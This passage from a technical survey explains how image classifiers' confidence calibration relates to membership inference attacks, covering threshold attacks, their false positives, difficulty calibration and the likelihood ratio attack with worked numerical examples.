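| Tiny-ImageNet | Pretrained residual, 50 layers | 0.9996 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, 110 layers | 0.994 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 |

With ten classes, the predicted class's margin is smaller than this gap by at most log 9, or 2.2. At least a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images therefore had margins above 18.8, large enough that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly one. The gap was below 1 for 2.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 13.4% of CIFAR-100 images, so their predictions were close to changing.

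Ullah and Khojasteh describe these networks as severely overconfident, but the figures show only that their confidence scores are close to 1. A CIFAR-10 network could be right about nearly all of the images in the more confident half, which would roughly justify a score of 0.99999 on those images. They also argue that confidence depends more on the quality of the model than on the number of classes, because the Tiny-ImageNet network is more confident than the CIFAR-100 one despite having twice as many classes. That is plausible, but the three networks also differ in dataset, depth and pretraining.

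### Newer architectures and underconfidence

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they became larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no such general trend. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers were among the best calibrated. Vision Transformers cut an image into patches and relate them to one another with the attention mechanism used in language models. Neither family relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters in most earlier image networks. Both kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so it did not come only from a better average level of confidence.

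Size and pretraining did not explain the difference. Within most families, larger models were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues also compared versions of a 50-layer residual network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their calibration errors were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Architecture was the main remaining explanation, though the families also differed in how their developers had trained them.

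Some later models are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six ImageNet classifiers and found this in the three newest designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt was right about 86.2% of test images and had a calibration error of 9.4%. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older Vision Transformer was right about 81.8%, but its calibration error of 3.8% was mostly overconfidence, which puts its average confidence near 86%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

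It is not clear why the newer models are underconfident. Large-scale pretraining cannot be the whole reason, because the overconfident Vision Transformer had it too. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes, but did not test them separately.

Training on softened labels is a likely cause of underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues found one strongly underconfident family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing. When they trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing, more smoothing gave lower confidence. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) notes that mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, can have a similar effect. Both methods remove the target probability of exactly 1, which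 otherwise keeps the margins growing.

Comparisons between these studies are only approximate, because calibration error depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 such bins. In one group of residual networks, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. A difference between 1.6% and 2.1% may therefore mean little, but one between 16.5% and 1.3% is too large for binning to explain.

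### Calibration on unfamiliar images

A classifier often has to handle images that differ systematically from its training data, such as those from another hospital's scanner. Researchers call this distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so an overconfident model becomes more overconfident.

For an underconfident model, the same change can reduce the calibration error. Hekler and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a second test set that other researchers collected using the original procedure. The older models' calibration errors rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, while those of the three newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, BEiT and EVA went from underconfident to well calibrated or slightly overconfident. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

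Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned against interpreting it as robustness. The model is underconfident on clean images, and its low confidence happens to match its accuracy at a certain level of corruption. After they recalibrated every model on clean images, corruption increased the calibration error of each one.

This also limits what temperature scaling can do. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the confidence for clean images only. For EVA, the correction raises confidence, and Hekler and colleagues found that it made the calibration error 1.8 and 3.4 points worse than no correction under the two most severe levels of corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with 16 pretrained networks that classify satellite images. Under simulated cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite data had an average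 calibration error of 40.0%, and the general-purpose ones 24.1%. After temperature scaling, the errors were 40.3% and 25.1%. That study trained only a final layer on top of each network, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammography and wildlife photography. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. After a further test, the researchers attributed this to the pretraining rather than to the models' larger size.

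This seems to conflict with Minderer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data made no difference. One possible explanation is that even their least pretrained networks learned from 1.3 million ImageNet images, so additional images had less effect.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit the temperature in temperature scaling. They added about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration on shifted data but sometimes worsened it on familiar data.

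The underconfidence of recent ImageNet models may not carry over to medical uses. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of these models' architectures on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images. Convolutional networks, both old and new, were the best calibrated, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found that networks without convolutions were better calibrated. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration got worse for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from how the models were trained, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

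### Near-certainty far from the training data

For many networks, confidence can approach one on inputs unlike anything in the training set. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The paper shows that multiplying all the features of almost any input by a growing number α makes the confidence in some class tend to one.

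The proof uses the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. As long as no ReLU switches between these states, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of these states, so the input space divides into finitely many regions. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line, so it can cross only finitely many boundaries before it enters a region that it never leaves.

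In that last region, the logit of class k has the form s_k α + a_k, where s_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest slope s_k eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead then grows linearly with α. For example, if two classes have logits of 0.3α and 0.1α + 1, the first class leads by 0.2α − 1. At α = 1, the network predicts the second class with confidence 0.69. At α = 5 the classes are tied, and at α = 55 the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.99995.

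The theorem requires that no region gives two classes identical slopes for every feature. Such identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network. The theorem does not cover transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear. No fixed temperature prevents the effect, since dividing the logits by T only means α must be larger.

Pixel values have a limited range, so a real image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To find out how much scaling was needed, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing values of α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after they clipped those values back into the range, each network still gave at least 98.7% of the images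 a confidence above 95%.

Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average top confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise, compared with 0.949 on real test images. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the image that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000, although the results still looked like noise. An attacker who tries to reconstruct training data by searching for high-confidence inputs can end up with similar noise.

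Training can reduce this problem. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give all classes equal probability on noise, including the most confidently classified noise they could find nearby. Average confidence on noise found by the same search fell from 1.000 to 0.112, and test error did not increase. But average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects from other classes, stayed at 0.764.

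### Confidence on training and test examples

Nearly all calibration studies measure only test data, but for membership inference it matters how confident the network is on its training data too.

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measured calibration on the training and test sets throughout training. In their main experiment, a small Vision Transformer learned to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic images. Early on, its calibration error was below 5% on both sets, even though it still misclassified more than 20% of test images. As training went on, it fitted the training images almost perfectly and became nearly certain about most images. Its calibration error fell to about zero on the training set, but on the test set it rose almost to the fraction of images the model misclassified.

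Networks that saw new images in every epoch, and so could not memorize them, stayed well calibrated on both the training and test sets. Across several architectures, Carrell and colleagues found that the gap between test and training calibration error was never larger than the gap in classification error. They present this as a pattern in ordinary cross-entropy training that may have exceptions. They trained without data augmentation, although most practical image classifiers use it.

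A little arithmetic connects these results to membership inference. Call average top confidence minus accuracy the model's excess confidence. Then

training confidence − test confidence = (training accuracy − test accuracy) − (test excess − training excess).

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its excess confidence equals its calibration error. The three invented models below are all calibrated on their training data and have the same test accuracy.

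| Model | Training accuracy | Training confidence | Test accuracy | Test confidence | Test calibration error | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Models A and B have the same test calibration error, but the average difference in confidence between training and test examples is five times as large for A. Model C is more overconfident than A, yet its difference is smaller because its confidence is almost as high on test examples as on training examples. Test calibration error alone therefore does not measure how much a model's confidence differs between members and non-members. Similarly, ConvNeXt is underconfident on test images, with an average confidence of about 77%, but this does not show how confident it is on its training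 images.

Model C is close to the end point of long training, where confidence is near 100% on both training and test data. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) argues that overconfidence at that point mostly reflects lower test accuracy. It proves this pattern for one constructed example, in which linear classifiers trained on a small and a large dataset both become arbitrarily confident, but the one trained on less data is less accurate.

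These differences are in top confidence, but an attacker who knows the correct labels can use true-label confidence instead. If model C's top confidence were one on every example, average top confidence would be the same on the training and test sets. True-label confidence would still average 1.00 on the training set and only 0.90 on the test set, because it would be zero for the 10% of test examples that the model gets wrong.

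## Attacks that apply one confidence threshold to every example

The simplest membership attacks query the model once and compare a single score with the same threshold for every example. Attackers commonly use the loss, the top confidence or the entropy as the score. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over all classes, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share.

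The table gives the three scores for the earlier photograph, with probabilities of 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse.

| Score | Attack says "member" if the score is | If the photo shows a cat | If it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | low | 0.066 | 3.07 |
| Top confidence | high | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Entropy | low | 0.274 | 0.274 |

Only the loss depends on the correct label, so only the loss attack can treat the model's mistakes as evidence of non-membership. The other two attacks would treat a confident mistake as a sign of membership, but they don't require the attacker to know the label.

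*ML-Leaks* (2018) describes a way to choose the threshold on top confidence without training any shadow models. The attacker queries the model with 1,000 random inputs, such as images with random pixel values, which stand in for non-members. Setting the threshold so that 10% of these inputs exceed it worked well on most of the datasets tested. No fixed threshold, such as 0.5, worked on all the datasets. Top confidence and entropy gave almost identical AUCs, above 80% on several datasets. But some of the target models were extremely overfitted. The CIFAR-100 model was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.

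These attacks are still used as standard tests. For example, *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) evaluates a defence against all three. The attacks also require few resources. Jebreel and colleagues put an attack in their least demanding category if it needs no extra models, uses a trivial decision rule and makes at most 100 queries per example, and a threshold attack needs only one query.

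### Attacker advantage and the generalization gap

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how much an attacker can gain from overfitting. They define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack with advantage A has accuracy (1 + A)/2.

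Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B. Yeom and colleagues consider an attacker who calls an example a non-member with probability loss/B, and a member otherwise. The true-positive rate is then 1 minus the average training loss divided by B, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus the average test loss divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / B.

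The difference in brackets is the generalization gap. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then B is 1, and the attacker labels an example a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly. The advantage is then training accuracy minus test accuracy. If a model has 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, the attack labels every member and 60% of non-members as members, so its advantage is 0.4 and it is right 70% of the time.

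Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so the formula does not apply directly to a threshold on it. In practice, such a threshold can be more accurate than flagging every correctly classified example as a member, because members also tend to get higher confidence than correctly classified non-members. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy gap of 8 points and a CIFAR-100 network with a gap of 40 points. The attack was right 59.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on CIFAR-100, whereas flagging every correctly classified example would be right 54% and 70% of the time.

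In their experiments, Yeom and colleagues used the average training loss as the threshold, since developers often publish it. They tested networks trained on small datasets, with 7,500 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack found more than 99% of members in every case, which is possible because a few badly fitted examples can raise the average well above the typical training loss. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were members, was 69.4% on CIFAR-10, 87.4% on CIFAR-100 and 50.5% on handwritten digits. The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues had somewhat higher precision, at 72–74%, over 99% and 51.7% respectively.

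Since the test sets were balanced, these figures also give the loss attack's false-positive rates of about 44%, 14% and 98%. Even on CIFAR-100, where the attack looks strong, it wrongly classified about one in seven non-members as members.

A small generalization gap does not guarantee privacy, even though a large one guarantees that some attack has an advantage. Yeom and colleagues proved this by constructing a malicious training procedure. For each training record, it uses secret keys to compute a few extra inputs with arbitrary labels, and adds them to the training set. An attacker with the keys can then test any record by recomputing those inputs and checking whether the model returns the matching labels. On handwritten digits, this gave an advantage of at least 0.9 for large enough networks, although the gap in accuracy was under 2 points for most of them. Ordinary training does not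 add such inputs, so this result doesn't establish how much ordinary models with small gaps leak.

### Why high confidence does not identify members

An attack's average advantage can come entirely from recognising non-members. Suppose half of all images are easy, and a network gives them margins spread evenly between 10 and 20 whether or not they were in its training set. The other half are hard, with a margin of 6 for members and 1 for non-members. The table shows the attack's results as the threshold rises.

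| Flag if margin exceeds | Confidence at threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

With the best threshold, the attack is right 75% of the time, and every image with a margin below 3 is a non-member. But raising the threshold to avoid flagging non-members makes the attack useless, because the highest margins all belong to easy images. Only hard members have a margin of 6, but any threshold low enough to flag them also flags every easy non-member.

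Carlini and colleagues' results have the same pattern. The loss attack was right 59.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% of the time on CIFAR-100, but it found 0.0% of members on either dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

Rounding explains little of this failure. When Carlini and colleagues replaced the loss with the margin, calculated to limit rounding errors, the attack found 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as guessing. Using a separate threshold for each class did not help at low false-positive rates either.

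The remaining problem is that examples differ in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's losses on networks that had trained on it with its losses on networks that had not. Some images had a low loss even on networks that had not trained on them, while others had a fairly high loss even on networks that had. A loss that is normal for one image when it is left out of training can therefore be normal for another when it is included. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) deals with this by comparing each example's score with the scores expected for that example.

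### False positives on standard models

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, studied how often such attacks wrongly identify examples as training data. They trained a small convolutional network, an 18-layer residual network and an EfficientNet on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images each. Training accuracy was at least 99%, but test accuracy was 59% to 71%.

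The researchers ran three attacks on each network. One applied a threshold to the top confidence, and another applied one to the entropy. The third fed the three highest probabilities, sorted in descending order, to a small neural network that predicted membership. To set up the attacks, they trained one shadow model per target, with the same architecture and training procedure but different images. They chose thresholds that gave a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate on the shadow model.

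| Target network | Members flagged, by top confidence | Non-members flagged, by top confidence | Non-members flagged, by top three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 87.5% | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| Residual, 18 layers | 92.3% | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| EfficientNet | 79.6% | 50.0% | 53.4% |

The entropy attack had nearly the same false-positive rates as the top-confidence attack. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 67% of the images the top-confidence attack flagged on the residual network were members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, that share would fall to 19%. Hintersdorf and colleagues discuss using membership inference in court to prove that a company trained on data it had no right to use, but these error rates are far too high for that.

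On CIFAR-10, the false positives had an average top confidence between 0.9998 and 1.0000, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the non-members that the attacks correctly rejected. For a 50-layer residual network trained to recognise 120 dog breeds, the averages were about 0.998 and 0.75. Some difference is unavoidable for the top-confidence attack because it selects images by that score. But the attack using three scores selected almost equally confident images, which suggests that the second and third scores added little.

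The network in the dog experiment started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the source of the dog photographs. Pretraining may therefore have included many of the supposed non-members, which could have raised the network's confidence on them.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also tried the attacks on images from other sources, none of which were in the training data. These are the shares of those images that the top-confidence attack flagged as members.

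| Images | Small convolutional | Residual, 18 layers | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Cat faces | 39.4% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| STL-10 (photographs of similar classes) | 39.1% | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.6% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| House numbers | 13.1% | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 test images with shuffled pixels | 87.4% | 58.4% | 19.2% |
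| CIFAR-10 test images with values multiplied by 255 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

False positives are common on images that resemble the training data and much rarer on images of house numbers. Images with shuffled pixels gave very different results for different networks, which is a problem for the *ML-Leaks* method of choosing a threshold from random inputs. If random inputs behave like shuffled images, the threshold would be too strict for the small convolutional network and too lenient for the EfficientNet.

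Any attack with a false-positive rate above zero can produce any number of false positives if given enough images. Hintersdorf and colleagues stress that an image generator can produce an unlimited number, but the false-positive rate and the number of non-members a real attacker would consider matter more. For example, an attacker who already has someone's photograph has no reason to test shuffled pixels.

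### Scaling an input to make it look like a member

The images multiplied by 255 illustrate a theorem in the same paper. For a classifier with ReLU activations, multiplying almost any non-member by a large enough constant makes a score-based attack classify it as a member. The proof builds on the result of Hein and colleagues that top confidence tends to one as the multiplier grows. An attack that flags every input whose top confidence exceeds a threshold τ < 1 will therefore flag the scaled input once the multiplier is large enough. The same argument applies to attacks that threshold entropy, because entropy falls to zero as top confidence approaches one.

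Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not fully cover attacks that use a trained classifier, because such a classifier could respond unpredictably to some scores. The argument does not cover the loss attack either, because scaling makes the network certain of some class, but not necessarily the correct one. If the network becomes certain of a wrong class, its confidence in the true label goes to zero, the loss grows without limit, and the loss attack classifies the input as a non-member.

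The theorem does not apply to the EfficientNet, which does not use ReLU, but the attack still flagged 91% of its scaled images. These images have pixel values far outside the normal range, and an attacker would not usually scale a photograph before testing it. The theorem matters more when someone other than the attacker supplies the candidates. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that one could hide members among non-members altered to get the highest possible confidence.

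### The claim that overconfidence is a defence

Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude from these results that overconfidence protects training data. The attacks rely mainly on top confidence, and an overconfident network also gives many non-members a top confidence near one, so a high score is weak evidence of membership. They therefore expect a trade-off in which networks that are less confident on unfamiliar inputs expose their training data more. In their experiments, label smoothing reduced overconfidence and made all three attacks stronger. They also suggest that no meaningful membership inference attack may exist.

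The evidence supports a conclusion only about attacks that apply one rule to every example. All three attacks do this, using either a threshold or a small classifier, and none accounts for how confident the network would be about a particular image if it had not trained on it. All three classify an image with a margin of 12 as a member, even if networks that never trained on it usually give it a margin of 13. Hintersdorf and colleagues expected other kinds of attack to give similar results but did not test any. On Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss attack found none at that rate.

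The reported false-positive rates also depend on the chosen thresholds. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose thresholds that balance true positives against false positives. This is reasonable for measuring average performance, but an attacker who wants few false positives would set a much stricter threshold. They do not report how many members the attacks would find at a very low false-positive rate. The attacks still revealed a good deal on average. For example, the top-confidence attack on the 18-layer residual network had an AUC of 77.5%.

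### Scores from several queries

An attacker without shadow models could instead query the target several times with altered copies of an image. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, blurred each image in five steps and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original prediction fell. They reasoned that networks rely on fine detail to classify memorized images, so blurring should reduce confidence more for training images than for others. They tested this on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 by federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and combine the resulting models. They reported an AUC of 88%, compared with 75% for a threshold on the loss.

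Later that year, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki tested the idea more thoroughly and reached the opposite conclusion in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (October 2026). They compared a conventionally trained network with one they deliberately overfitted by training it on only 5,000 images without data augmentation. They evaluated every score on the same 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

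| Target (training / test accuracy) | Score | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (97.2% / 91.7%) | Top confidence | 53.7% | 0.9% |
| | Best blurring score | 51.3% | 1.0% |
| Overfitted (100% / 54.9%) | Top confidence | 94.3% | 2.1% |
| | Best blurring score | 73.5% | 6.5% |

Blurring at first increased the average difference in confidence between members and non-members. On the overfitted network, the difference rose from 0.216 for the original images to 0.294 after three steps. But confidence also became more variable within each group, so the groups overlapped more, and the AUC of the confidence score fell from 94.3% to 78.9%. Contrary to the original reasoning, removing the finest detail reduced confidence more for non-members than for members.

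Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki then tested 1,206 scores derived from the blurred images, including entropy and the difference between the two highest probabilities. They chose the score that performed best on half the examples and tested it on the other half. On the overfitted network, the chosen score had an AUC of 94.1%, about the same as plain confidence. On the conventional network, the chosen score had an AUC of 56.3%, but a different score performed best each time they retrained the network, and the improvement disappeared when they used all the examples.

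They also fitted a logistic regression to all the scores, using the true membership labels. Its AUC was 93.7% on the overfitted network and 49.9% on the conventional one. They go too far in treating this as an upper limit for attacks without training, because a regression with roughly as many scores as fitting examples can easily overfit, and a better method might extract more information.

The study does not explain the 88% in *Res-MIA*. The earlier target had a test accuracy of about 85%, so it differed from both later targets. However, when the researchers repeated the original blurring method on the conventional network, the method's AUC was 52.1%, still lower than plain confidence. The later comparison is more convincing because it covers two levels of overfitting and many more scores, though it is limited to CIFAR-10 and one architecture.

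On the overfitted network, top confidence separated members from non-members very well on average, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it found only 2.1% of members, while the best blurring score found 6.5%. This comparison is imprecise because a 1% rate allows only ten false positives among 1,000 non-members, but it suggests that blurring may identify a few unusual members that a confidence threshold misses.

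Adding random noise has not worked better than blurring at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack by Jayaraman and colleagues that adds noise to an image and measures how the loss changes. Even with 100 noisy copies of each image, the attack found 0.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

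## Attacks that compare an example with its own expected confidence

A single confidence threshold fails at low false-positive rates because networks are nearly certain about many images they never trained on. An attacker can correct for this by using shadow models to measure how confident similar networks are about the same image. All the attacks in this section do this, but those that estimate more about each image need more shadow models.

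### Difficulty calibration

The simplest correction, used in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021), is to train shadow models without the candidate example and subtract their average score from the target's score. The paper calls this difficulty calibration, which is unrelated to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the score is minus the loss, an easy non-member gets a calibrated score near zero because the target and the shadow models all have a low loss on it. A hard member gets a high calibrated score because only the target has a low loss on it.

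The table gives the AUC of the loss attack before and after this correction. "Augmented" means the target trained on randomly altered copies of its images, which reduces overfitting.

| Target | Plain loss | Corrected, 1 shadow model | Corrected, 10 shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 60.3% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
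| CIFAR-100, augmented | 81.2% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| German credit records | 54.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |

One shadow model provides most of the gain. But the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation fell from 71.2% to 65.7%, even though its AUC rose. Watson and colleagues explain this with a cruder attack, which flags an example as training data if the target model classifies it correctly and a shadow model does not.

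Their CIFAR-10 target classified 94.6% of its training images and 74.0% of new ones correctly, so flagging every image it gets right would catch those shares of members and non-members. A shadow model also classifies roughly 74% of the target's training images correctly, so flagging only the images that the shadow model gets wrong and the target gets right catches about 21% of members. The two models are usually both right or both wrong on non-members, and in the experiments the target was right and the shadow model wrong on 8% to 12% of them. If that rate is 10% and there are equal numbers of members and non-members, the share of flagged images that are members rises from 56% to about 67%, although the attack misses most members.

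The correction can weaken the attack when the score is top confidence. On CIFAR-100 without augmentation, it lowered the AUC from 85.2% to 70.7%. Watson and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes. For a hard member, the target may be certain of the right class while the shadow model is equally certain of a wrong one. Both top confidences are then near one, so their difference is close to zero. With true-label confidence the difference would be large, because the target's would be near one and the shadow model's near zero.

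### The likelihood ratio attack

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues estimates how much an image's score varies between networks and how much training on the image would change it, neither of which an average measures. It treats membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses: the target trained on the example, or it did not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what the attacker observes under the first hypothesis, divided by its probability under the second.

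By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, flagging the observations with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest true-positive rate for any given false-positive rate. Each flagged observation adds its probability under the first hypothesis to the true-positive rate and its probability under the second to the false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore the increase in the true-positive rate per unit of increase in the false-positive rate, so the best test flags observations from the highest ratio down until it reaches the permitted false-positive rate.

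Nobody can calculate the probability that training produces one particular network with millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce the network to a single number, its margin on the candidate example. The attack has these steps:

1. Draw random datasets from the same population as the target's training data, and train shadow models on them, half with the candidate example and half without it.
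2. Ask each shadow model for its true-label confidence p on the example, and convert it to the margin log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve with its own mean and variance) to the margins from the models trained with the example, and another to the rest. These are the IN and OUT distributions.
4. Query the target, convert its confidence to a margin, and divide the height of the IN curve at that margin by the height of the OUT curve.
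5. Flag the example as a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

The lemma guarantees the best test only among tests that use this one number, and only if the attacker knows the two distributions exactly. LiRA has to estimate them, so it is not guaranteed to be the best attack.

Training a new set of shadow models for every candidate would take a lot of computation. Instead, the attacker can put each example from a large pool into a random half of the training sets, then use the same shadow models to test every example in the pool. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for the CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet. A CIFAR model took them about six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours.

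### Opposite verdicts from the same confidence

If the IN and OUT distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the likelihood ratio has a simple form. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, writes it as

log ratio = (IN mean − OUT mean)/σ² × (m − midpoint),

where m is the target's margin and the midpoint is halfway between the two means. The attack thus checks which side of the midpoint the target's margin falls on, then gives the result more weight if training on the example normally makes a large difference.

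Suppose a target returns a true-label confidence of 0.999, which is a margin of 6.91, for each of two images. The first is an ordinary photograph that is easy for any network to classify. The second is unusual, and networks that have not trained on it tend to get it wrong. All the standard deviations are 1.5.

| | Easy image | Unusual image |
|---|---|---|
| IN mean | 9 | 6 |
| OUT mean | 7 | −1 |
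| Midpoint | 8 | 2.5 |
| Target's margin | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| (IN mean − OUT mean)/σ² | 0.89 | 3.11 |
| Log ratio | −0.97 | 13.7 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.38 | about 900,000 |

The same confidence is weak evidence that the easy image is a non-member but overwhelming evidence that the unusual one is a member. If half of all candidates are members, the easy image has a 27% chance of being one. Even if only one candidate in 10,000 were a member, the odds that the unusual image is one would be about 90 to 1.

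The figure of 900,000 is unreliable because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions. The target's margin is 5.3 standard deviations above the unusual image's OUT mean, and a Gaussian puts only about one value in 15 million that far out. No attacker trains enough shadow models to check whether the Gaussian is accurate there. If both Gaussians are replaced by a bell curve with much heavier tails (a Student t distribution with six degrees of freedom, with the same centres and scales), the ratio falls to about 340. The easy image's ratio barely changes, from 0.38 to 0.37, and the verdict for each image stays the same.

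The example also shows which members LiRA can find. If the attacker flags only images with a ratio above 1,000, the unusual image must have a margin above 4.7, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.991. About 80% of networks trained on the image exceed that margin, compared with 0.007% of networks not trained on it. The easy image would need a margin of 15.8, which only about three in a million networks trained on it would reach. Hintersdorf and colleagues' argument that near-certainty on non-members hides the members therefore holds for the easy image but not the unusual one.

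Carlini and colleagues found that unusual training images are the most exposed. They added 1,000 images from other sources to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then measured the distance between each image's IN and OUT means, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. This ratio is 0.67 for the easy image above and 2.33 for the unusual one. Most ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored close to zero. Similar photographs from ImageNet scored somewhat higher, CIFAR-100 images with random labels higher still, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels highest. A network that has not trained on a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" will usually be confident that the photograph shows a cat. Its margin for "truck" is then very negative, so its confidence on an unseen image helps the attacker by widening the gap between OUT and IN.

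### Why the attack uses margins

LiRA needs scores that a Gaussian can describe, and confidences near one fit a Gaussian poorly. Networks that have not trained on the easy image mostly give it margins between 5.5 and 8.5, one standard deviation either side of 7. Margins of 5.5, 7 and 8.5 correspond to confidences of 0.9959, 0.9991 and 0.9998. These values cluster near one and trail off below it, while a Gaussian is symmetric and would give some probability to impossible confidences above one. The loss is also skewed, because it is roughly e^−m when the margin m is large. At the same margins it is about 0.0041, 0.0009 and 0.0002, so its distribution has a long tail on one side. Margins have no upper or lower limit, and they still differ clearly when the confidences are all close to one.

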